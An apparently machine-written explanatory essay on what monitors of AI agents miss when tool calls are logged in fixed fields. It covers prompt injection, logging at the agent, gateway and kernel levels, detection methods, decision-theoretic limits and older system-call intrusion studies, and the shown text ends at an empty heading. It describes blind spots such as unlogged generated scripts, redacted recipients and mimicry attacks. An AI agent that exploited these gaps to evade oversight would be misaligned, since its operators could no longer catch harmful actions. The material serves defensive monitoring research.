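# What monitors of AI agents miss when actions are recorded in fixed fields

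## How an agent's action becomes a record that a monitor reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. It requests a tool call, receives the result, and requests another until it has finished. Companies use agents to write code, search databases and handle correspondence. Agents sometimes cause harm, either by mistake or because they follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material they read, which is called prompt injection. Operators therefore run monitors, which are programs or second models that read records of an agent's actions and flag or block some of those actions.

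Many systems record every agent action using a fixed schema, which is a list of fields chosen in advance. Typical fields are the tool's name, the time, the length of the message and whether the call succeeded. A monitor that works only from these records cannot react to anything the fields don't record.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, divide a typical agent into three parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that runs the tools, and a control loop that carries prompts, calls and results between them. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write the loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ of past actions $a$ and the observations $o$ that came back, and a policy $\pi$ selects the next action:

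$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T})$$

Here $G$ is the objective and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools. A trace, the ordered records of one run, contains the actions and sometimes the observations. A record of the action $a_t$ alone omits the history and objective that led to it, and many records contain only part of $a_t$.

### One email in five steps

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to email the third-quarter sales report to Priya, a colleague in finance. The model receives the request in ordinary English, along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts.

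The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with specific values, called arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for how agents find and call tools, the agent's software sends a `tools/call` request in JSON, a text format for labelled values. In Priya's case, the tool is `send_email`, and the arguments are her address, a subject line, a body and the path of the file to attach.

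Next, the tool runs. An ordinary program has to ask the operating system to open a file or reach the network, and each such request is a system call. On Linux, `openat2` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` starts another program. To send the report, the email tool opens the file, reads it, connects to a mail server and writes the message to the connection, so one tool call results in several system calls.

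In the fourth step, software writes a record to a log. The table shows the call beside a plausible record of it. The record's fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a published format for monitoring data in which a call's arguments and result are optional.

| | Tool call | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Tool type | – | `function` |
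| Call ID | `call_7f3a` | `call_7f3a` |
| Recipient | `priya@example.com` | – |
| Subject | "Q3 sales report" | – |
| Body | "Hi Priya, here is the report." | – |
| Attachment | `/reports/q3_sales.pdf` | – |
| Start and end | – | 10:42:07.1 to 10:42:07.9 |
| Outcome | – | no error |

The record leaves out the email's recipient, subject, body and attachment, whatever the mail server returned, and the file and network events from the third step. It also lacks the employee's sentence, which was never part of the call, so a monitor reading the record can't check whether Priya was the person the employee meant. The record adds a start time, an end time and an outcome, but the outcome is weak evidence that the action was correct. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that operators treat an ordinary web service as healthy when it returns the success code HTTP 200, but that this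 code is not evidence that an agent acted correctly.

Finally, the monitor reads the record and correctly lets the email pass. It would also pass an email that sent the payroll file to a stranger, because the two records could be identical except for the ID and the times.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes a sample record of an email sent through its Simple Email Service, as stored in its audit log, CloudTrail. The record has fields for the recipients, subject and body, but each contains only the string `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS`. It still shows the sender's address, the time to the second, the network address of the machine that made the request, the client software and a message ID. Another field marks the call as read-only, even though sending a message changes something outside the sender's account. CloudTrail stores entries in no particular order, so anyone reading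 them has to reconstruct the order of events from the timestamps.

AWS (2025) added logging of email sending to CloudTrail in April 2025. Before then, customers who wanted such a log had to build and run their own storage for it. The feature is off by default, and it does not cover email sent through the email service using SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail.

### Three places to make a record

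The record in the table could come from the agent's own software, from a gateway between the agent and its tools, or from the operating system. Its possible contents depend heavily on which of these produced it.

Most developers log from inside the agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that wrappers, callbacks and hooks in the agent's own framework were the dominant methods. This code can read the employee's request, any plan the model wrote down, the call and the result, so it can connect Priya's address with the sentence that named her. But it covers only the components that developers have fitted with logging. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), the trace may omit scripts that the agent generates on the fly, compiled programs and child processes (programs started by other programs). If the agent had sent the report by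 running a short script, the log might show only that a script finished without error. Monitoring also relies on the agent's software to record its actions truthfully.

A tool gateway is a program that relays an agent's tool calls to the tools. Liu and colleagues built their detector on gateway logs because confidentiality often prevents an operator from seeing an agent's prompts or reasoning. They take each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls from the gateway. For the email, the logs would include the full address, text and file path, plus the mail server's reply, but not the employee's request. The gateway also cannot record what a tool does after the call reaches it. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes a related gap: even when logs exist for both the calling side and the tool's side, nobody can follow a call from end to end unless some identifying context travels with it.

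The operating system is the lowest of the three points. A monitor can use eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to record every file that the agent or its child processes open, every connection they make and every program they start. It would catch the script that the agent's own log missed. For Priya's email, it would record the path of the report and the network address of the mail server, but not normally her name, because the message travels over an encrypted connection. If the email tool runs on another company's machine, the local system calls show little beyond a connection to that machine. System calls also don't show why an action was taken. Zheng and colleagues observe that a monitor at this level cannot tell a harmless agent saving a data analysis script from a hijacked agent saving malware.

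Their own system, AgentSight, reads the agent's traffic with its language model just before encryption and just after decryption, then matches that text to the system calls that follow. Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of approaches combine internal context with outside observation, partly because doing so requires working out which agent and which step an outside event belongs to. Conventional computer security has long had the same division. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, advised most organisations to monitor both the network and the individual machines, since each kind of monitor detects some events that the other cannot.

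### Two ways to reach a verdict

Misuse detection compares each record with descriptions of known bad behaviour. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, call this signature-based detection, where a signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One of their examples is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called `freepics.exe`. The method is very effective against known threats but poor against new ones and even slight variants, since changing the file name is enough to break that match. In its simple form it also does not track earlier events, so it misses an attack spread over several steps when no single step is suspicious. The example signature depends on the email's subject line and the attachment's name. The record of Priya's email contains neither, so a rule based on that signature could never fire.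 A rule that forbids the agent to use `send_email` at all would still work.

In anomaly detection, the monitor builds a profile of normal activity during a training period, typically days or weeks, and flags large departures from it. A profile might include the number of emails a user sends, which can be counted from a bare record. If the office agent usually sends about a dozen a day, four hundred in an hour will stand out. This method may catch attacks that nobody has described yet, but it also produces many false alarms. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files and sets off an alert because it did not run during training. An agent that emails out every department's report at the end of the quarter could set off a false alarm for the same reason.

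The record also limits what a profile can contain. Liu and colleagues test their detector on an agent that directs clinic patients to departments. The detector first checks whether the order of tool calls fits past runs, then whether the calls make sense together. If a patient reports foot pain and is sent to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of calls can look familiar, and only the arguments and results show the mismatch. Using both checks and that content, the detector reached F1 scores of 0.93 on the clinic agent and 0.96 on a purchasing agent. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect. The team built the test set itself, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal cases for each agent, so the scores may not carry over to a live system.

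### Why designers fix the fields in advance

Leaving the recipient out of the record of an email can look careless. Usually somebody had a reason.

One reason to record only a short list of fields is volume, because it keeps each entry small. Prompts and model outputs are often large, and OpenTelemetry warns that they can exceed the size limits of the systems that store logs. AWS classes sending email as a "data event", a category that it says is often high in volume and that it charges extra for. Recording at a lower level of the system quickly increases the number of events. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a coding agent generated 521 events while trying to download and build a small project, even though AgentSight discards everything that does not come from the agent or its child processes.

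Speed matters most for a monitor that blocks actions, because it has to decide before, for example, an email is sent. Checking a few known fields against a list takes simple string comparisons. Scarfone and Mell say that tracking the state of many sessions at once is very resource-intensive. Free text is even slower to analyze. AgentSight sends its traces to a second language model and runs that analysis asynchronously because of the delay and expense, so a verdict can arrive after the action is over.

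Privacy is another reason to leave content out of a log. Emails contain a lot of personal information, and the engineers who maintain the log generally shouldn't read them. OpenTelemetry warns about sensitive information in both the arguments field and the result field, and it cites regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons to omit content. Redaction is usually done field by field. AWS's *Redact sensitive data from CloudTrail logs* explains that CloudTrail masks any field that a developer has marked as sensitive and, as a backup, fields whose names contain words such as "password". This masking protects Priya, but it hides a suspicious recipient just as well.

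Fixed fields also let a company compare agents from different makers. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a group of agents that help run computer systems. When every tool call and model call is recorded as a span (one timed step of a trace), the same software can analyse both the agents and the systems they look after. But Wang and colleagues caution that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. For example, one email tool could log success when the mail server accepts a message, and another only once the message has arrived.

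Finally, people can check rules written over named fields. Scarfone and Mell's examples include a rule that flags a log entry with status code 645, which indicates that someone has switched off a machine's auditing, and one that flags a username of 1,000 characters where the maximum is 20. An analyst can read either rule, run it on last month's logs and explain to a colleague why it fired. Scarfone and Mell note that with anomaly detection, analysts often struggle to work out why an alert appeared or whether it was a false alarm. However, a readable rule can refer only to fields that the designer chose to include before seeing the attack.

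## Why different actions can look the same to a monitor

A more capable monitor reading the same record would be no better at telling Priya's email from the one that sends the payroll file to a stranger.

Some notation makes the point exact. Let $x$ stand for an action together with its circumstances: the tool and its arguments, the request behind the call, the state of the files and accounts involved, and whatever the call changes. The encoding is a function $E$ that turns $x$ into a record, $r = E(x)$. The monitor's rule $D$ then turns the record into a probability of raising a flag. If $E(x_1) = E(x_2)$, it follows that

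$$D(E(x_1)) = D(E(x_2)).$$

A monitor with fixed rules gives both actions the same verdict. A language model acting as a monitor may answer differently from one reading to the next, so it could flag the payroll email and pass Priya's, but the reverse is just as likely.

The call ID differs for every email, but it doesn't help because the software assigns it without regard to what the email contains. The time might help slightly if harmful emails tend to go out at night, but for simplicity we assume it doesn't.

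Recording every argument would separate these two emails, but some harmful calls are byte-for-byte identical to harmless ones. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) took the final tool call from each of 123 task plans in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that may encounter planted instructions. Ray made two versions of each case with the same call and the same instruction text. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which nobody had authorised to give instructions. A judge that sees only the call must score both versions the same, so it can only guess which is unauthorised. When judges could also see the context, including where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967 at ranking the unauthorised version as more suspicious, where 0.5 is guessing. Models with 3 billion and half a billion parameters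 scored 0.561 and 0.500 respectively.

The same problem arises when several agents share a job. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unlabelled graph of which agents interacted is not enough to tell whether their work had proper support or whether the right agent did it.

### The lowest cost that a record allows

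A monitor can still do useful work when harmful and harmless actions share a record, because it can choose which mistake to make. Suppose each false alarm costs $c_F$ and each missed attack costs $c_M$. Among the actions that share record $r$, let $h_r$ be the number of harmless ones and $m_r$ the number of harmful ones. A monitor that flags this record with probability $q$ has an expected cost of

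$$q\,c_F h_r + (1-q)\,c_M m_r.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end: always flag the record, or never flag it. The best possible monitor makes the cheaper choice for each record, and its total cost is

$$C^* = \sum_r \min(c_F h_r,\; c_M m_r).$$

No monitor that reads only these records can have a lower expected cost on the same actions.

Suppose an office agent sends 1,000 emails, 980 harmless and 20 harmful, and all of them have the same record, so a monitor can't tell them apart. If missing a harmful email is as bad as 50 false alarms, then passing every email is as bad as 1,000 false alarms (20 × 50), while flagging every email produces 980. The best policy is therefore to flag every email, but this is barely better than having no monitor, and few offices would tolerate it.

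Now add one field, which records whether any recipient is outside the organisation. It is true of 60 harmless emails and 18 harmful ones.

| Record | Harmless | Harmful | Cost of flagging | Cost of passing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recipient field | 980 | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | Flag |
| Outside recipient: yes | 60 | 18 | 60 | 900 | Flag |
| Outside recipient: no | 920 | 2 | 920 | 100 | Pass |

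With the new field, the lowest penalty falls from 980 to 60 + 100 = 160. The monitor catches 18 of the 20 harmful emails, or 90%, and flags 60 of the 980 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 6.1%. The other two harmful emails went to people inside the organisation and have the same record as 920 harmless emails, so the monitor could catch them only by flagging all 922.

If a miss and a false alarm count the same, recording the field does not lower the minimum number of errors. Without the field, the best policy is to pass every email, which misses all 20 harmful ones. With the field, passing everything is still best, because harmless emails outnumber harmful ones even among those going outside, 60 to 18. But AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, with ties counted as half. Plain accuracy is therefore a poor way to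 judge whether a field is worth recording when attacks are rare.

Whether the field helps also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The field improves the best achievable result only if a miss is between about 3.3 and 460 times as bad. Below that range, the best monitor passes everything with or without the field, and above it, the best monitor flags everything.

Ray derives the same rule for a guard that decides before a tool call runs. If $p$ is the probability that the call breaks the policy, $\lambda$ the cost of letting a violation through and $w$ the cost of blocking a harmless call, then for a single decision the guard should block when

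$$\lambda p \ge w(1-p).$$

With $\lambda = 50$ and $w = 1$, the threshold is $p = 1/51$, or just under 2%. The 1,000 emails taken together are at exactly 2%, but the field splits them into one group at 23% and another at 0.2%, which makes both decisions much easier. Ray also proves a version that needs no costs. For any given share of violations that a guard may miss, there is a minimum rate of blocking harmless calls that applies to every rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information.

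This limit predates AI agents. In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) treated normal use and misuse of a computer as two random processes that generate transactions. They showed that the difference in how often the two processes produce each kind of transaction limits how accurate a detector can be. If every email has the same record, the two processes don't differ in the records they produce, so a detector can't use those records to tell misuse from normal use.

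### Comparing one record with another

Adding a field splits each group of matching records into smaller groups. The best monitor can always ignore the split, so the minimum loss can fall but can't rise. Two standard results extend this reasoning to any kind of processing.

Software computes the record from the action, and the monitor computes its verdict from the record. Under the data-processing inequality, the verdict cannot contain more information about whether the action was harmful than the record does, and the record cannot contain more than the action and its circumstances did. Information here means mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Passing the record through a second model or asking for a longer explanation may help the monitor use what the record contains, but neither can restore a deleted recipient. A monitor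 that looks up the recipient on the mail server can exceed this limit only because it has obtained another record.

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they support. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three conditions that Blackwell proved equivalent.

In that paper's terms, source B is a "garbling" of source A if someone with A's signal could produce B's by adding noise or removing detail. Any strategy available with B is then also available with A, so every decision-maker does at least as well with A, whatever their prior beliefs and however harmful each kind of mistake would be. Conversely, if every decision-maker does at least as well with A, then B is a garbling of A. Deleting a field is a simple garbling, so an operator can tell that the fuller record supports decisions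 at least as good without first knowing how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Often, though, neither of two records is a garbling of the other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if one source cannot be reproduced by garbling another, the first gives a better result in at least one decision problem. In the email example, suppose the designer has room for only one extra field and must choose between the recipient and whether the attachment comes from the payroll folder. The attachment comes from that folder in 2 harmless emails and 8 harmful ones.

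| | Outside recipient | Payroll attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails with the field true | 60 | 2 |
| Harmful emails with the field true | 18 | 8 |
| Lowest cost if a miss equals 50 false alarms | 160 | 602 |
| Lowest cost if a miss equals 1 false alarm | 20 | 14 |
| Information about harm | 0.060 bits | 0.041 bits |

The recipient field is far better when misses are much worse than false alarms, and the payroll field is better when both errors are equally bad. Mutual information alone can't determine which field is better, since the recipient field has more of it but is still worse when the errors are equally bad. Recording both fields would be at least as good as recording either alone, no matter how bad each error is.

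Intrusion detection researchers have used such measures to study their own data. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (Lee and Xiang, 2001) proposed entropy, information gain and other measures for describing audit data and explaining how well a detector performs on it. *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) proposed a set of metrics, including one for how well a system's chosen features represent the data. This metric helps to show whether poor detection comes from the record or from the detector, which need different fixes.

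### What an extra field does not guarantee

The formula gives the loss for the best possible monitor, which has the right counts. A real monitor may do no better with a richer record.

A field may not help separate harmful emails from harmless ones. For example, a field for emails sent before noon might be true of 490 harmless emails and 10 harmful ones, exactly half of each. The lowest cost is then 490 + 490 = 980, the same as without the field. The tool type in Priya's record doesn't even divide the emails into groups, because it is `function` for every email.

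A field can also be false, for example because an attacker supplied its value. The formula still applies, but only if the counts come from records that include such false values. An operator who estimates the counts from records without false values will expect the monitor to perform better than it does.

A field with too many possible values creates a different problem. Suppose the record contains each recipient's full address, and no two of the 1,000 emails went to the same one. The formula then gives zero for this log, because every record is unique and no harmful email shares a record with a harmless one. That zero doesn't predict how well the monitor will judge the next email, which goes to an address it has never seen. Recording the call ID would give the same misleading zero, since each call has its own ID. The operator needs counts for the actions the monitor will face, and with 20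 harmful examples these are much easier to estimate for a yes-or-no field than for a thousand addresses. Grouping addresses by organisation discards information but may leave something a monitor can learn from. Operators therefore need to measure how much full arguments help in practice, for system calls as well as for agents' tool calls.

Some monitors also use good information badly. In Ray's test of identical calls, the smallest judge gained nothing from the context that helped the 7-billion-parameter judge so much. Less input can even be better. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) contains examples in which merging some possibilities before they enter a noisy channel leads to better decisions than keeping them distinct. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, which concerns discarding detail from the channel's output. A language model that reads long records imperfectly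 is something like a noisy channel, so trimming its input could improve its verdicts, even though an ideal reader would keep every field.

Finally, the formula treats the actions as a fixed set, but an agent may act differently after being blocked. Ray describes two systems that produce the same traces and the same judge error rates as long as nobody intervenes. After a block, the agent in one system attempts no further violations, while the agent in the other may attempt a new one. The two systems need different amounts of blocking to stay safe, and an operator cannot tell from logs of unblocked runs which one they have.

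### Rules about events that a monitor cannot see

Some monitors enforce a rule by stopping a program just before it breaks the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone by any later step. This is because the monitor watches only one run, cannot see future steps, and must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

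One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened and, if it has, stop the program when it next tries to send. But this works only if the monitor can detect every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The office agent can send messages with `send_email`, which is easy to spot, but it can also send them through a generated script, whose record may not show whether it sent anything.

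The monitor could enforce a stricter rule that it can check, such as one that forbids any script after a file read. This would prevent the forbidden messages but also stop harmless scripts. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run, which is like flagging all 1,000 emails.

Other rules concern how an agent's possible runs compare with one another. For example, a rule that an agent's replies must not depend on a secret is broken if the agent would have replied differently had the secret been different. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that for rules of this kind, a monitor that judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm detects no violations.

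*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds a distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. Basin and colleagues require that the observed trace determine whether a run complies. A rule against emailing payroll files to outsiders doesn't meet this requirement if the record omits recipients and attachments, because a compliant run and a violating one leave the same trace. The monitor must then either stop both runs, which violates what Basin and colleagues call transparency (the requirement to leave compliant runs alone), or allow both, which violates soundness (the requirement to prevent violations).

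A monitor may see an event but be unable to prevent it. Basin and colleagues compare two rules. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking any login that comes too soon. The other requires the system to fulfil every request within three time units. No monitor of this kind can enforce that rule, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, and the monitor cannot stop the clock. They prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when every violation results from an action the monitor could have prevented, a program can decide whether a finite run is still compliant, and a run in which nothing has happened yet counts as compliant. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same two limits, on what a safeguard observes and what it controls, to AI systems. The record of Priya's email includes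 an end time and an outcome, so a monitor that waits for the complete record can report a bad email only after it has been sent.

Ray proves that a guard that decides before an agent's irreversible tool call can enforce a safety rule if and only if it can tell from the facts available to it which histories comply with the rule. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on how much an agent may transfer to any one recipient. The guard keeps a running total for each recipient and day, using a trusted clock. If the record omitted the amounts, the guard could count the transfers but not calculate their total.

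Later records sometimes reveal what an earlier one left out. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe systems that report $p$ at every step and may suffer an error the observer cannot see. If the system always switches to reporting $r$ after an error, the observer can work out what happened, though in one version the switch may take arbitrarily long. If the system goes on reporting $p$ forever, the observer never finds out. Bollig uses a system of the same form to illustrate opacity, the guarantee that an observer never learns of a secret event.

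When a record doesn't show whether a rule was broken, a monitor can report that. Bollig's monitors have three verdicts, which are that the rule holds, that it is broken, or that the result is unknown. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a third truth value for gaps in a monitor's information, such as messages that have not yet arrived. A complete log can also leave the result uncertain. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), no events are missing, and the uncertainty comes entirely from events that the monitor cannot distinguish. A check for missing entries would therefore find nothing wrong with the log of Priya's emails. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) requires a verifier to establish that its evidence is complete before it issues a definite verdict. For a rule about recipients,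 a monitor reading Priya's record would have to report "unknown" for every email. The operator would then have to send them all, hold them all or have someone open them.

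## System call monitoring with and without arguments

Researchers monitored system calls long before they monitored AI agents, and their early monitors recorded only the name of each call. Later monitors also recorded the arguments, such as the path of the file a program opens. Comparing the two kinds gives some idea of how much recording arguments helps.

### Learning the order of call names

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modeled a monitor on the immune system, which learns what belongs to the body and reacts to everything else. Their monitor would learn what a program normally does and react to anything else. They studied programs that run with administrator rights, mainly the email delivery program `sendmail`, because such programs can do the most damage and behave in limited, stable ways.

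In the training stage, software lists the names of the system calls that a program makes in normal use. It slides a window of fixed length along the list and notes, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. The paper gives an example with a window of four calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

`mmap` maps a file or a block of memory for the program to use, and `getrlimit` looks up a resource limit. The software turns this trace into a table of normal pairs.

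| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | – |
| `close` | – | – | – |

The monitor then slides the same window over a new trace and counts the pairs that are missing from the table. Suppose the fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`. The trace now has four unfamiliar pairs, one of which is an `open` directly after another `open`. If a trace has $L$ calls and the monitor checks $k$ later places for each, the number of pairs is

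$$k\left(L-\frac{k+1}{2}\right).$$

In the example this is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so 22% of the pairs are new.

The team sent `sendmail` 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 different pairs. Other programs were easy to tell from `sendmail` because roughly 5% to 32% of their pairs were missing from its table. The four attacks the team ran stood out much less, with between 0.3% and 4.2% new pairs. An innocent error, in which two accounts kept forwarding a message to each other, produced 1.8%, more than two of the attacks did.

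The attack with the lowest share of new pairs used an email to make `sendmail` start a decoding program that overwrote a file. Much of the harm depended on which file was overwritten, and the file's path is a system call argument. Forrest and colleagues ignored arguments, timing and whatever a program does between calls because they wanted to test how well the simplest record would work. For Priya's email, their method might record `openat2`, `read`, `connect`, `write`, and for the payroll email it would record the same four names in the same order.

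A monitor of this kind can miss mimicry attacks, in which the harmful calls follow an order that the program also produces in normal use. *Improving Attack Detection in Host-Based IDS* names two other classes of attack that monitors miss when they concentrate on call names. One is an attack on security-critical data, where the program makes its usual calls but with a changed value, such as a different user ID. The other is a race condition, where an intruder gets access to a file before a privileged program has restricted it. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss race conditions, because the privileged program behaves normally throughout. They also expected it to miss an intruder who uses somebody else's account.

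Their method had many successors. *An Immune-Inspired Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Twycross and Aickelin, 2009) describes versions that store whole sequences of six calls and count the positions at which a new sequence differs from a stored one. One successor, pH, delays a suspicious program instead of killing it. A false alarm then does less harm, since the user may not notice the delay. Some later systems also record where in the program each call came from, but for years most of them still ignored arguments.

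### Four models of a normal argument

The monitor in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) instead reads the arguments and ignores the order of the calls. It extends a system from *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003). It keeps a separate profile for each system call that each program makes, with up to four models for each argument.

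The first model looks at the length of a string. Attackers often have to pass a program far more text than it normally receives, and this text can turn up in the arguments of a system call. During training, the model estimates the mean length $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance:

$$P(|x-\mu|>t) < \frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}.$$

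For a new string of length $l > \mu$, the model sets $t = l - \mu$ and returns

$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}.$$

If paths average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a path of 30 characters gets a score of 25/100 = 0.25 and one of 520 characters gets 25/250,000 = 0.0001. Strings no longer than the mean get 1, because only long strings count as suspicious. The bound is loose, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It also gives a graded score, whereas a list of permitted lengths would give only yes or no.

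The character model counts how often each character occurs and sorts the frequencies from highest to lowest, without recording which character each belongs to. The string "passwd" gives 0.33 for the repeated "s" and 0.17 for each of the other four characters. The sorted frequencies fall slowly in ordinary paths, very fast in a string that is mostly one repeated character, and hardly at all in binary code. A chi-squared test compares the sorted frequencies of each new string with the average from training.

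The structure model simplifies the string by replacing each letter or digit with its type and merging repeats, so `/etc/passwd` becomes slash, lowercase, slash, lowercase. It then learns a grammar from the simplified training strings. It starts with a grammar that produces exactly those strings and merges parts of it for as long as the simpler grammar still fits well. A new string gets 1 if the grammar can produce it and 0 otherwise.

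The last model handles flags and user IDs, which usually come from a short list. If a web server has only ever switched to an account with limited rights, a switch to the administrator's account gets a score of 0.

Mutz and colleagues combine these scores into one verdict with a Bayesian network, because a simple sum would treat an unreliable score like a reliable one. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones influence which. The root variable is whether the call is normal or anomalous. Each model's score depends on that variable and on how much confidence the model deserves, which is low if the training values varied widely. The network also includes two links between models. A short string reduces the weight of the character test, because it has too few characters for reliable statistics. The network also does not treat the character and structure scores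 as independent evidence, because strange characters tend to produce a strange structure. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of an anomaly exceeds 50%. In their tests, when both methods were set to catch every attack, the network produced half as many false alarms as a simple sum.

Mutz and colleagues state that the design assumes an attack will affect the arguments of system calls and that the affected values will differ substantially from normal ones. It therefore misses attacks whose arguments look normal.

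The monitor judges whether an argument is normal using models that keep much less than the full argument. Suppose the office agent's email tool usually attaches files such as `/reports/q3_sales.pdf`, then one day opens `/payroll/q3_wages.pdf`. Both paths are 21 characters long and have the same structure and almost the same sorted character frequencies. The record contains the word "payroll", but the models discard it, so they are in effect a second encoding inside the monitor. *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis*, by Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, gives a more serious example. The structure model cannot distinguish `/tmp/tempfilename` from `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Unix systems keep users' encrypted passwords.

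### The comparison on the 1999 data

Mutz and colleagues compared their monitor with Forrest's on data that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated in 1999 for testing intrusion detection. They trained on two weeks without attacks and tested on two later weeks. The test covered 127,635 system calls from seven programs and 25 attacks on four of them. All 25 were buffer overflows, in which a program receives more input than it has set aside room for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory.

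| Program | Attacks | Missed, call sequences | Missed, arguments | False alarms, call sequences | False alarms, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `eject` | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `fdformat` | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `ffbconfig` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `ps` | 14 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| `ftpd` | 0 | – | – | 21 | 14 |
| `sendmail` | 0 | – | – | 75 | 8 |
| `telnetd` | 0 | – | – | 99 | 17 |
| Total | 25 | 3 | 0 | 208 | 39 |

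Most of the measured gain is in false alarms, which fell by 81%. The difference in misses is weak evidence because the two methods disagreed about only three attacks. If they were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same method a quarter of the time. The arguments don't account for the whole drop in false alarms, since a version of the sequence method that ignored order also missed three attacks but raised only 116 false alarms.

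Mutz and colleagues excluded two kinds of attack from their count. The first was network scans, which leave nothing in the system call log. The second was policy violations, in which somebody obtains secret information because an administrator set the access rules wrongly. Mutz and colleagues say their monitor can't detect these violations because the information leaks through "normal" use of the system. An agent that sends the payroll file to a stranger with its ordinary email tool is closer to a policy violation than to a buffer overflow.

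The data also have serious flaws. Maggi and colleagues showed that a script that flags any argument longer than 500 characters catches every buffer overflow in the data with no false alarms. The comparison therefore tested arguments on attacks that a very simple argument rule can catch. The monitor didn't need the text of the arguments to catch them, since a record with one field for the length of each argument would have been enough.

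Normal behaviour in the data is just as uniform. Maggi and colleagues counted five runs of `fdformat` and seven of `eject` in the training data. `telnetd`, a remote login server, used only about a dozen different argument values in training. The file transfer sessions always involved the same users and the same few files. A profile built from such data is very narrow. It may raise more false alarms than one built from realistic data, but it also makes attacks unrealistically easy to spot.

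Even the figure of 39 false alarms is hard to reproduce. When Maggi and colleagues ran the publicly released version of the 2003 software on six of the seven programs, it wrongly flagged 12 runs, containing 360 flagged calls. The original authors had reported 39 for the same programs, and Maggi and colleagues could not tell whether 39 was a count of runs or calls. A different release, different settings or corrupted data could also explain the gap. Maggi and colleagues still concluded that the software performed well overall. They also found that the structure model did not help on this data. Without it, the software caught as many attacks, and all 198 false alarms on `telnetd` calls disappeared.

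Mutz and colleagues ran two other tests under more realistic conditions. In one, they set up a typical internet server, trained the monitor for about an hour and ran it for five more. It raised 15 false alarms and then caught all three of their attacks. In the other, they trained the monitor for two days on their research group's own mail server and ran it for the next five. It wrongly flagged 15 of 496,255 system calls, or about three a day. This is roughly a tenth of the rate on the Lincoln data, and it is probably the best evidence that a monitor can read arguments without overwhelming its operator. They launched no attacks on the mail server, so the test does not show how many the monitor would have missed there.

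### Using order and arguments together

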